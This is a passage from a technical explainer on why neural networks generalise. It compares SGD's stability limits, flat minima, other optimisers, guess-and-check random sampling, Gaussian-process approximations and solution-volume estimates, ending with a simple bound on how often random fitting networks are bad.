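The penalty is also zero at every interpolating solution where the gradient vanishes, so it does not favour one such solution over another. It can only affect which one training reaches by changing the path. In a linear model, even this has no effect, because training reaches the same solution whatever the step size.

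### What random batches add

At an interpolating solution under squared loss, the gradient is zero for every training example, and so for every batch. The gradient noise is therefore also zero, and SGD would stay at any such solution if it landed there exactly. Whether SGD settles at a solution depends on whether small displacements from it shrink or grow.

Wu, Ma and E illustrate this with one weight, two training examples and two minima. At $w=0$, the loss on each example has a curvature of 2. At $w=1$, the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2. Full-batch gradient descent with $\eta = 0.7$ multiplies a small displacement by $-0.4$ at either minimum, so both are stable. SGD picks one example at a time, and at $w=1$ it multiplies the displacement by either 0.86 or $-1.66$, so the expected squared displacement grows by 75% per step. SGD leaves this minimum and ends at $w=0$, where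 it multiplies the displacement by $-0.4$ whichever example it picks.

They call the general quantity non-uniformity. It measures how much curvature varies between training examples:

$$s = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i^2 - H^2\Big)},$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on example $i$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For batches of $B$ examples out of $n$, their stability test requires

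$$\text{sharpness} \le \frac{2}{\eta}, \qquad s \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{B(n-1)}{n-B}}.$$

For small batches, the second limit, on non-uniformity, is about $\sqrt{B}/\eta$. A larger step size tightens both limits, while a smaller batch tightens only the second.

In the CIFAR-10 runs with $\eta = 0.01$, non-uniformity was about 350 with full batches and about 100 with batches of four, for which the limit is 200. Sharpness was also lower with the smaller batches, although the limit on non-uniformity does not require this. Wu, Ma and E observed that the two quantities were roughly proportional in the trained networks, but did not derive this relationship.

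They also used the limits to predict which runs would leave a minimum. On FashionMNIST with 200 randomly labelled examples added, full-batch training with $\eta = 0.1$ reached a solution with a sharpness of 19.9 and a non-uniformity of 51.7. They then continued training from this solution with other settings.

| Continued with | Relevant limit | Leaves the minimum? | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
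| Batches of 100, $\eta = 0.1$ | non-uniformity 100 | no | 29.1% |
| Batches of 4, $\eta = 0.1$ | non-uniformity 20 | yes | 27.6% |
| Full batches, $\eta = 0.3$ | sharpness 6.7 | yes | 27.3% |
| Full batches, $\eta = 0.5$ | sharpness 4 | yes | 27.5% |

The test error at the start was 28.6%. All the predictions were right, and leaving the starting point took only a few steps, far fewer than a random walk over a barrier would need. Larger steps without batch noise lowered test error as much as small batches did. The reduction was about 1 percentage point with the random labels and 0.2 to 0.7 points without them, small enough that differences between runs could account for some of it.

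Stability under SGD can exclude minima that are not sharp, as well as sharp ones. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) cites a proof that stability under SGD bounds the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, whereas stability under full-batch gradient descent bounds only the largest eigenvalue, or sharpness. A minimum with a curvature of 1 in 1,000 directions has a sharpness of 1 but a trace of at least 1,000.

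*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, under a suitable definition of stability, SGD from a random start has a positive probability of ending arbitrarily close to a given minimum if and only if that minimum is stable. Stability therefore determines which solutions are possible, but not how often each one occurs, which still depends on basin volume.

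### Full-batch training that matches SGD

In Wu, Zhu and E's runs, full-batch training made nearly twice as many mistakes as SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, showed that such a gap is avoidable. They trained modern architectures on CIFAR-10 with full batches and explicit regularisation, and reached test accuracy comparable to a strong SGD baseline. They suggest that full-batch training looks worse partly because researchers have spent far more effort tuning settings for small batches.

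Full-batch training can match SGD's test error on CIFAR-10, so batch noise is not necessary to reach it. However, full-batch training needed explicit regularisation to do this, so the noise may still have an effect.

One explicit penalty that helps full-batch training is the squared gradient norm, the same quantity as in the modified loss. Its success looks like support for Barrett and Dherin's account, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe a confounder. If the penalty is $\tfrac{\tau}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$, a step on the one-weight quadratic multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta S - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\tau S^2$. Training then becomes unstable at the lower sharpness

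$$S = \frac{\sqrt{1 + 4\tau/\eta} - 1}{\tau}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.04$, the limit drops from 200 to 78, and the sharpness of a convolutional network they trained this way levelled off at about 78. Plain gradient descent would need a step size of about 0.026 to have the same limit. The penalty may therefore reduce test error by lowering the limit on sharpness, though they offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it on Geiping and colleagues' networks.

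How one computes the penalty matters as well. Its slope involves $H\nabla L$, which one can approximate by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

$$H\,\nabla L(w) \approx \frac{\nabla L\big(w + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(w)\big) - \nabla L(w)}{\varepsilon}.$$

*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that the finite distance between the two points used to compute the gradient penalty itself favours solutions in the rich regime. Two programs that implement nominally the same penalty can therefore reach different solutions.

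### Flat minima and test error

The flat-minima hypothesis is that SGD tends to select flat minima and that flat minima generalise well. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* credits the first claim to Keskar and colleagues (2017) and the second to work from the 1990s. The stability results support the first claim, at least for large steps and small batches, but the second needs separate evidence.

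Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the weights changes the sharpness but not the function. Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber (2022) note in *On Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks based on Loss Surface Implicit Regularization* that the output of a ReLU network stays the same if all the weights in one layer are multiplied by a positive number and those in another layer are divided by it. In the network with output $w_1w_2x$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same function, with a sharpness of 4 and 200 respectively. A network with low test error can therefore be arbitrarily sharp.

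The run in the first table of this section, for example, moved from beside a minimum with a sharpness of 32 to one with a sharpness of 4.7. Josz shows that normalised gradient descent, where the length of each step does not depend on the slope, ends at $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, the flattest minima of this loss, with probability 1 if the steps shrink slowly enough. All of these minima compute the same function, so showing that a training method finds flatter minima is not enough to show that it finds better functions.

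Cross-entropy loss causes a similar problem, because a network can become flatter just by growing more confident in the same labels. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that sharpness usually drops late in training with this loss, because the loss's second derivative shrinks as predictions become more confident. With two classes that derivative is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label, so it falls from 0.09 at $p=0.9$ to 0.0099 at $p=0.99$.

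Sharpness could still predict test error among ordinary runs, which do not rescale their weights arbitrarily. Wu, Ma and E plotted sharpness and test error for 200 networks and found that flatter ones tended to do better, more clearly when some training labels were random. But they varied sharpness by changing the step size, batch size and starting weights, any of which could also affect test error in another way. They also constructed a case where the flatter solution is worse. Fan, Sandlund and Ko found that more training data lowers test error even though it shrinks the low-loss volume.

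Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber derive a guarantee from the loss surface without using sharpness. They study gradient descent with added normal noise and show that, under certain conditions, it ends up close to one of $K$ sets of minima and stays there. The gap between training and test loss is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d \log K} + P\,D\,\delta\,\sqrt{\log h}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $d$ is the largest number of dimensions of any of these sets, $\delta$ is the distance within which the weights stay, $D$ is the depth, $h$ is the largest width, and $P$ is the largest product of the layers' spectral norms. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, but it can come in through $d$, because the minima of a large network can form sets with very many dimensions. Once $d$ is comparable to $n$, the first term alone is about 1 or more. The conditions are also strong. The loss has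 to be convex along the path to the nearest minimum, and the step size has to shrink at least as fast as $1/t$.

### Where other optimisers end

Changing the optimiser changes the stability limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues give the limits for two kinds of momentum, where $\beta$ is the share of the previous step that carries over:

$$\text{Polyak: } \frac{2+2\beta}{\eta}, \qquad \text{Nesterov: } \frac{2+2\beta}{(1+2\beta)\,\eta}.$$

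With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the limit on sharpness is 380 for ordinary (Polyak) momentum and 136 for Nesterov momentum, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. In their experiments, sharpness rose to the predicted limit each time. Polyak momentum therefore allows sharper minima at the same step size, so the limit on sharpness probably doesn't explain Liu and colleagues' finding that momentum almost cancels the effect of a bad start. Momentum also makes steps up to $1/(1-\beta)$ times longer, here ten times, in directions where the slope stays the same, and this may have carried the weights away from the bad region.

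With adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the limit on sharpness changes during training. In the simplest version, all weights share one running average $\nu$ of the squared gradient norm, the step size is $\eta/\sqrt{\nu}$, and the limit is $2\sqrt{\nu}/\eta$. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, which raises both $\nu$ and the limit. An adaptive optimiser can stay in a region that would be too sharp for plain gradient descent with a fixed step size.

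Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the oscillations also push adaptive optimisers towards lower curvature, where they can take larger steps. The two effects oppose each other, so we can't tell from stability alone whether Adam ends at flatter or sharper minima than SGD. The researchers compared training paths but did not measure which optimiser generalises better.

L-BFGS, an older method, is a clearer case. It multiplies the gradient by an estimate of the inverse Hessian. After this rescaling, the curvature is about 1 at every minimum, so a step size up to 2 is stable at almost all of them, however sharp they are. On FashionMNIST with some random labels, Wu, Ma and E found that L-BFGS reached a solution with a test error of 30.5%. Starting from that solution, full-batch gradient descent left the minimum and reached 29.2%, and SGD with batches of four reached 26.8%.

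They suspected that the same mechanism explains reports that adaptive optimisers generalise worse than SGD, but said this needed more work. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon favour different norms in linear classification, so they probably don't all reach the same solutions in deep networks. But the 3.7-point difference between L-BFGS and SGD is small compared with the gap of almost 69 points that Huang and colleagues found between ordinary and poisoned networks on SVHN. The choice of optimiser seems to affect which fairly good solution a network reaches, but comparing optimisers has so far given no reason to think that gradient descent is needed to avoid terrible ones.

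### Estimating the regularisation from trained weights

For most practical training recipes, nobody can derive the implicit regularisation mathematically. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure it instead. They treat the final weights as if they minimised $L + R$, where $R$ is an unknown penalty. At such a minimum the two slopes cancel:

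$$\nabla R(w) = -\nabla L(w).$$

One can compute the right-hand side, choose a family of penalties, and find the member whose slope fits best.

In the earlier problem with the single input $(1,2)$ and target 5, suppose we stop unpenalised gradient descent early, at the weights $(5/6, 5/3)$. The output is 25/6, so the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\cdot x - y)^2$ has gradient $(-5/6, -5/3)$. The penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ has gradient $\lambda w$, which cancels the loss gradient when $\lambda = 1$. Training to the end with this penalty would therefore give the same weights, and in this sense early stopping acts like a penalty on large weights.

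Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on deep ReLU networks trained with known penalties on absolute and squared weights. It recovered the strengths of both penalties accurately when neither strength was very large or very small. They then tested it on early stopping in linear regression with ten inputs, where theory predicts a penalty described by a symmetric 10-by-10 matrix. One run gives ten equations for the matrix's 55 independent entries, so they combined runs on ten data sets and recovered the matrix.

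They also fitted a simpler penalty, with only ten parameters, to a single run. It differed from the true matrix, yet training with it reproduced the early-stopped weights. An estimated penalty can therefore lead to the right solution even if it doesn't accurately describe what training does.

The method was less successful with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. Analyses of linear models liken dropout to a penalty on squared weights. For networks trained on MNIST, the simplest such penalty, which has one strength for all the weights, explained only a small share of the slope even at its best fit. When Rudoler and colleagues retrained the networks with that penalty instead of dropout, the networks did not recover their original test performance.

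The method has a more basic limitation for interpolating solutions. If the squared loss is exactly zero, its slope is also zero, so the estimated penalty is zero whichever solution training has reached. In the one-example problem, $(1,2)$ and $(1.8, 1.6)$ would both give $\lambda = 0$, so the method could not detect from the final weights any sign that training had favoured one over the other.

Rudoler and colleagues' second version uses the path instead, comparing each update with the change gradient flow would have produced. Applied to full-batch training, it recovered the coefficient $\eta/4$ that Barrett and Dherin derived. But because its reference is gradient flow, it does not detect any preference that gradient flow already has, such as the one for sparse solutions in diagonal networks with small starting weights.

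## Replacing gradient descent with random sampling

Gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS all use the gradient of the loss, so comparing them cannot show whether generalisation depends on it. Guess and check finds solutions without using the gradient. It draws all the weights at random, keeps them if they fit the training data, and otherwise draws again. Any network it keeps is a typical solution, meaning an interpolating solution drawn at random from the chosen distribution over weights. If typical solutions have low test error, networks can generalise without gradient descent.

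The volume hypothesis predicts that randomly sampled weights that fit the training data will usually generalise well. It claims that, among weights that fit the data, those that generalise well have far more solution volume than those that do not. Solution volume is the probability that random weights fit the training data without any training. Wu, Zhu and E's argument concerned basin volume, which depends on where training ends.

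The two kinds of volume can lead to exactly the same answer. In the earlier model with two weights, the training example requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and leaves the difference $w_1 - w_2$ free. Suppose both weights start as independent standard normal numbers. Gradient descent moves them by equal amounts, so it brings the sum to 2 without changing the difference. Guess and check keeps only the draws whose sum is very close to 2. The sum and difference are independent, so this selection doesn't change the distribution of the difference. Both methods therefore give predictions for the new input $(1,0)$ with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The two methods also agree for any other linear model whose weights start as independent normal numbers with equal variance.

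Gradient descent and guess and check can also give almost completely different results. In the earlier example of a single weight between 0 and 10, gradient descent reached a very sharp minimum from 90% of starting points, because a long slope led down to it. Guess and check would nearly always accept a weight near the flat minimum instead, since few random draws land at the bottom of a narrow dip. Experiments are needed to determine which of these cases real networks resemble.

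### The cost of guessing

If random weights have a 50% chance of matching each two-class label, independently of the others, fitting 16 examples takes $2^{16}$ draws of the weights on average, or about 65,000. Each further example doubles the number, so 32 examples take about 4 billion draws. With ten classes, each example multiplies the number by ten, so fitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels would take $10^{50{,}000}$ draws.

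A network whose random functions suit the data does better than a coin flip. Let $P_n$ be the probability that random weights fit the first $n$ examples. Then

$$\frac{P_{n+1}}{P_n} = \text{the share of networks fitting the first } n \text{ examples that also get the next one right.}$$

This share is the accuracy of guess and check on an example it has not yet used. At 80% accuracy, fitting one more example takes 1.25 times as many draws. If the number of draws doubled with every example, the accepted networks would predict new labels no better than chance.

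Guess and check is still infeasible for large training sets. Suppose its test error is 1.6% after 10,000 examples and higher before that. Each example then multiplies the number of draws by at least $1/0.984$, so fitting all 10,000 takes at least about $10^{70}$ draws. Researchers have therefore either worked with a few dozen examples or used an approximation.

### Gaussian processes in place of guessing

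Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used a formula instead of drawing random networks until one fit the training data. The input to each unit of a wide layer is a sum of many random terms, so the outputs of a random wide network on any set of images are close to jointly normal. In the limit of infinite width they are exactly normal, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs on two images are correlated. This limit is a Gaussian process, which can be conditioned on the training labels by calculation.

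They used it to compare individual functions as well as test errors. In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images. They defined a trained network's function as the labels it gave to 100 test images, so with two classes there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They trained the network a million times with SGD, stopping at zero training error, and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

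The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results with both methods. The two probabilities for each function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

So few functions can dominate only if each low-error function is, on average, far more likely than each high-error one. There are 4,950 functions with two mistakes on the test images and about $10^{29}$ with 50. For the functions with two mistakes to have the higher total probability, each must be on average more than $10^{25}$ times as likely as a function with 50. Mingard and colleagues checked this by flipping some of the test labels and estimating the probability of the resulting function. The probability fell roughly exponentially with the number of mistakes.

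The agreement on hundreds of functions is less remarkable than it looks. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, and that some images were much harder than others. The probability of a function is therefore approximately the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. SGD and random sampling will give similar probabilities to all the common functions if they misclassify the same few images at about the same rates. That is still a substantial similarity, but it involves only a small set of error rates.

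The match held for several other optimisers, for convolutional networks on FashionMNIST and for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. Optimiser settings still affected test error, though within a narrow, low range. With Adam and cross-entropy loss on MNIST, it rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512. Mingard and colleagues therefore separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from that of how tuning improves a network that already generalises. They attribute the first effect to the architecture and say the optimiser plays a part in the second.

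Gradient descent and random sampling no longer matched when 20% of the training labels were randomised. The table compares this experiment, which used 50 test images, with the main one. Shared functions are those that both methods found.

| Training labels | Test error, trained networks | Test error, Gaussian process | Trained networks with a shared function | Gaussian-process samples with a shared function |
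|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| 20% randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

With noisy labels, training found almost every function that random sampling produced often, but three-quarters of the runs ended at functions that random sampling never produced. Gradient descent did worse than random sampling in this case. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noise weakens the preference for low-error functions, making other influences on where training ends more visible.

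Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay near the infinite-width limit, and cite earlier work in which the Gaussian process closely approximated random networks of finite width. But they also cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who sampled finite networks by another method and found larger differences from SGD.

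The Gaussian-process calculation also differs from guess and check in the outputs it conditions on. With squared loss, it conditions on outputs close to $+1$ or $-1$, whereas guess and check accepts any output on the correct side of zero, so the calculation may favour networks that separate the classes more clearly. For cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues conditioned on the labels alone. This required a further approximation, and the match was looser but still strong.

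### Weakening the preference for simple functions

If the architecture is responsible for low test error, changing which functions it tends to produce should change the test error even when the training algorithm stays the same. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. Such a function is a list of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ functions. They measured the complexity $K$ of a function by how well its list of answers compresses.

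Random ReLU networks strongly prefer simple functions, with a probability that falls roughly like $2^{-K}$. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each function of complexity $K$ has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, all of them together have a total probability proportional to

$$2^K \times 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}.$$

At $a=1$ the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. At $a=0.8$, functions with complexity 100 are together about a thousand times as likely as those with complexity 50. Complex functions therefore dominate even if the preference is only modestly weaker.

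The size of the random weights barely affects the preference for simple functions in ReLU networks, but larger weights weaken it in networks with the S-shaped tanh function. Mingard and colleagues compared ten-layer tanh networks whose weights had a standard deviation setting of 1 or 8. They trained both on 64 of the 128 inputs with the same variant of SGD and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with larger weights had much higher test error. It still gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picks uniformly at random from the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on any target.

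This shows that SGD cannot make every architecture generalise well, but the experiment has a confounder. Larger random weights also change SGD's starting point, which can affect the solution it reaches. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by multiplying the probability of each complexity under random weights by the probability that functions of that complexity fit the data. The product predicted the main features of what SGD learned for both weight sizes, without any information about the training path.

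### Guess and check on small networks

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran guess and check on LeNet, an early convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights. The task was to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. The training sets had 2 to 32 images, and the test set had 10,000. They confirmed that some settings of the weights fit the training set but misclassify every test image.

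They drew each weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. The accepted networks had much higher test accuracy than linear models and about the same as networks trained with SGD. They also reported that wider networks did better under guess and check. If that is right, widening a network increases the share of generalising solutions among the weight settings that fit the training data.

The comparison with SGD depends on how Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases leaves its predictions unchanged, but lowers its loss if it already classifies every example correctly. They therefore divided out the size of each layer's weights before computing the loss, and compared only networks with a similar normalised loss. They noted in a talk on the work that SGD would do far better without this grouping, because most networks found by guess and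 check have a high loss.

This result therefore concerns solutions that classify the training images about equally confidently. SGD may still help by finding the more confident solutions much more often. Random sampling rarely finds those solutions, so they make up little of the solution volume, even if the ones it does find perform just as well.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two searches that need no gradient. Their conference slides describe pattern search, which picks a weight at random, moves it by a fixed step, and shortens the step when no weight gives an improvement. Random greedy search adds noise to all the weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. Both produced test accuracy similar to SGD's. But both reduce the loss step by step from a starting point, so their results depend on basins as well as on solution volume. Chiang and colleagues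 acknowledge that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis, but the experiments do show that a method can generalise without following the exact direction of the gradient.

### Why the guess-and-check results conflict

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. They collected 2,000 LeNets from each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn between $-1$ and 1, as in the earlier experiments, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network never changes its predictions.

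The standard method, Kaiming initialisation, uses smaller weights for units with more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. For a unit with 400 inputs, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.07. Weights drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.58, about eight times as large. Over five such layers, this would make the scores about 36,000 times as large. Once an example is on the correct side by a score difference of 20, its contribution to the gradient is multiplied by about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The version of SGD that Chiang and colleagues compared with random sampling therefore practically stopped as soon as it had fitted the training images.

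Peleg and Hein tested this explanation in two ways. First, they ran SGD from an ordinary initialisation and stopped it after one epoch, when its normalised losses were comparable to those of guess and check. SGD still had higher average test accuracy at equal normalised loss. Second, they started SGD from networks that guess and check had accepted, which already fitted every training image. Further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of these networks, and the results looked much like those from an ordinary initialisation. The networks that SGD reaches must therefore make up a small part of the solution volume for these 16 images.

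Another problem with the claim about width is that comparing networks at equal normalised loss may select better networks as width increases. Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss using the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer of $k$ units that passes its inputs on unchanged amplifies nothing, but its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{k}$, which doubles when the width goes from 25 to 100 units. A wide network can then have the same normalised loss as a narrow one only if its outputs are larger relative to the slope of its function, so that the training images lie further from its decision boundary.

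Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the network's output with respect to its input, measured on the training and test images. At equal values of this second loss, the accuracy of guess and check fell as networks got wider, the opposite of the earlier finding. They therefore based their main conclusion on the average test accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which needs no normalisation.

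They collected these averages for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Widening the networks clearly improved SGD but left guess and check about the same, apart from a slight improvement in the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability of finding a fit did not change with width either. These two findings support each other, because the ratio $P_{n+1}/P_n$ is the accuracy of guess and check on the next example, so if width doesn't change any of these probabilities, it can't change that accuracy. For matrix factorisation, Alexander and colleagues prove that extra width makes guess and check worse.

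Adding layers made guess and check do worse, while SGD either did worse or stayed the same. Randomly sampled weights also fit the training data less often. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD but the effect of depth to the architecture, since depth has this effect even without gradient descent.

The table sets out the main differences between the three sets of experiments.

| | Mingard and colleagues | Chiang and colleagues | Peleg and Hein |
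|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples in the main experiments | 10,000 | 2 to 32 | Up to 32 |
| Random networks | Gaussian process for infinite width | Accepted random draws | Accepted random draws |
| SGD's starting weights | Normal, with extreme values cut off | Uniform between $-1$ and 1 | Kaiming |
| What they compared | Probability of each function | Test accuracy at equal normalised loss | Average test accuracy of all fitting networks |
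| Result | Nearly the same on clean labels | Similar | SGD better, especially in wide networks |

Chiang and colleagues' data do not contradict Peleg and Hein's, because Peleg and Hein reproduced the near-tie between random sampling and SGD before removing its cause. The average over all networks that fit the training data is the fairer measure of whether gradient descent adds anything, because it does not require random sampling to match SGD's loss first. By that measure, gradient descent adds a lot when there are 16 training images.

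This is harder to reconcile with the near-equality at 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues found that the two methods matched much more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, so training set size may explain part of the difference. The infinite-width formula and its requirement that outputs be close to $\pm1$ may also contribute. Stopping SGD at the first fit probably explains little, since the match also held when they trained with Adagrad for 64 epochs past that point.

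### Architectures whose random functions are not simple

Random sampling can only succeed if random weights tend to produce functions that suit the data. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined which parts of an architecture create this tendency. They drew random weights, computed the network's output on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the result without any training. One of their measures splits the function into waves and averages their frequencies:

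$$C = \frac{\sum_k k\,c_k}{\sum_k c_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. A function with nine-tenths of its strength at frequency 1 and a tenth at frequency 10 scores 1.9. One with equal strength at every frequency from 1 to 10 scores 5.5.

Practically all random ReLU networks had low complexity, at any depth and with weights of any size. In networks built from tanh, sine or bell-shaped functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and with larger weights. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let signals skip a layer, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do in transformers, raised complexity. Width made no difference, which agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding for guess and check.

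Not all neural networks prefer simple functions. Researchers have settled on components that produce this preference, perhaps because networks built from other components did badly on ordinary data. Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose weights directly set the strength of each wave. With random weights, the functions it produced looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but the trained network was practically useless. This is some of the clearest evidence that gradient descent does not produce good generalisation on its own.

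A preference for simplicity helps only if the target is simple in the same sense. Teney and colleagues found that architectures that compute more complex functions at random weights can do better on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where the answer changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Their measurements also cover random networks that were not selected for fitting the data. Networks that fit a given training set may be a tiny and unusual fraction of these, so low complexity at random weights makes the volume hypothesis more plausible but does not establish it. For trained networks, the evidence is a correlation between complexity at random weights and complexity after training.

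### Measuring volume around trained networks

When nobody can draw a fitting network by chance, one can still start from a trained network and estimate how much volume surrounds it. Scherlis and Belrose did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated the probability that random starting weights would land close enough to the trained model to give almost the same predictions, with an average divergence below 0.01 nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). The answer was about

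$$\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}}.$$

That is roughly 39 bits of information for each of its 31 million weights.

Such estimates usually come out far too low, as described earlier, so the true probability may be much higher. The estimate also covers only one small region. Reordering hidden units gives other regions of equal size, but far too few to change the estimate much. The number of different functions that would have predicted text equally well matters more, and the estimate does not include them. It therefore shows that guess and check is hopeless in practice, but not how likely the method would be to find a good language model.

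Comparing volumes between networks is more useful than looking at the absolute numbers. The poisoned networks described earlier had less volume around them than normal ones. Scherlis and Belrose also found that the volume shrinks as a language model trains, which they interpret as the model's behaviour becoming more complex.

They distinguish two versions of the volume hypothesis. In the strong version, training samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume, weighted by their loss. They think this is probably false for real networks. A method that adds noise to each gradient step would sample this way in principle, but would take unrealistically long. In the weaker version, which they consider more realistic, the probability of ending in a region of low loss is proportional to the region's volume, but the optimiser may reach some points within it more often than others. Peleg and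 Hein's results are evidence against the strong version for LeNet with 16 images. They are compatible with the weaker version if SGD improves a solution without leaving its region, but the experiments did not test whether it does.

Fan and colleagues found small volumes around solutions that generalise well, and they also tracked how volume changes as the training set grows. The volume around nearly every solution shrinks, because additional images rule out some of the weights. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the volume follows a power law in the number of images over three orders of magnitude. It shrinks faster around solutions that fit only a small training set than around those that generalise. With more data, solutions that generalise therefore take up a larger share of the remaining volume, which improves the typical solution.

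The Swiss roll and modular arithmetic tasks did not fit the pattern. On both, the solutions that training found had less volume than solutions obtained with more data. Fan and colleagues point out that a group of many small solutions can still have most of the volume, and that the differences were small compared with the errors of the estimates. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the volume hypothesis hard to refute by measuring solutions one at a time. Guess and check avoids this problem by sampling from the total volume directly, but it works only on tiny training sets.

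### What sixteen images can show

Randomly sampled LeNets that fit 16 images of two digits have an average accuracy of about 83% on new images, where guessing would give about 50%. No gradient was involved, so the architecture and the structure of the images can produce real generalisation on their own. Gradient descent can also matter a great deal. In the same experiment, random sampling misclassified 17.2% of new images, while properly initialised SGD misclassified 3.7%.

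We can infer little about ordinary training sets from the size of this gap. LeNet had more than 600 weights for each of the 16 images, whereas the small Inception network in the CIFAR-10 experiments had 33 per image. Many different functions fit sixteen labels, so a preference added by the optimiser can have a large effect. Fifty thousand labels leave far fewer good alternatives but also require much finer distinctions, and a random network that fits them could be better or worse than the one SGD finds. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a guarantee for random fitting networks that improves with more data and is strongest when a much smaller network can closely approximate the target.

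Peleg and Hein's results on depth show that extrapolating from small training sets can be misleading. With up to 32 training images, adding layers made random networks worse and never clearly helped SGD. With enough data, however, deeper networks often generalise better than shallow ones. Peleg and Hein suspect the same is true of guess and check, but they could not test this because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of images.

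## Why a typical fitting network might generalise

Guess and check is infeasible on a large training set, but a short argument gives an upper limit on how often it would produce a bad network. The argument doesn't use gradients or depend on the number of weights in the network.

### The basic argument

Fix a distribution over weights before seeing any data, and suppose that every label agrees with some target function. Let $p$ be the probability that random weights compute the target, meaning that they agree with it on every input the source can produce. Call a function bad if its true error is above $\epsilon$. A bad function labels one random example correctly with probability below $1-\epsilon$, so it fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most

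$$(1-\epsilon)^n \le e^{-\epsilon n}.$$

On average over training sets, bad functions therefore have a solution volume of at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. The total solution volume is at least $p$, because weights that compute the target fit every training set. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{expected share of bad functions among those that fit} \;\le\; \frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{p}.$$

To bring this share down to $\delta$, it is enough to have

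$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Suppose $p = 2^{-1000}$, which is about 1 in $10^{301}$, and call a network bad if its true error is above 5%. With 10,000 examples, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. It falls to 1 at about 13,860 examples and to 1% at about 13,960, and with 20,000 examples it is below $10^{-133}$. For the same $p$, these figures are the same for a network with a thousand weights and one with a billion.

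The probabilities $P_n$ from the previous section lead to a similar result. $P_n$ is the product of guess and check's accuracies on each successive example, and it can never fall below $p$. If $q_i$ is the chance of a mistake on the next example after fitting the first $i$, then

$$(1-q_0)(1-q_1)\cdots(1-q_{n-1}) = P_n \ge p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_{n-1} \le \ln(1/p).$$

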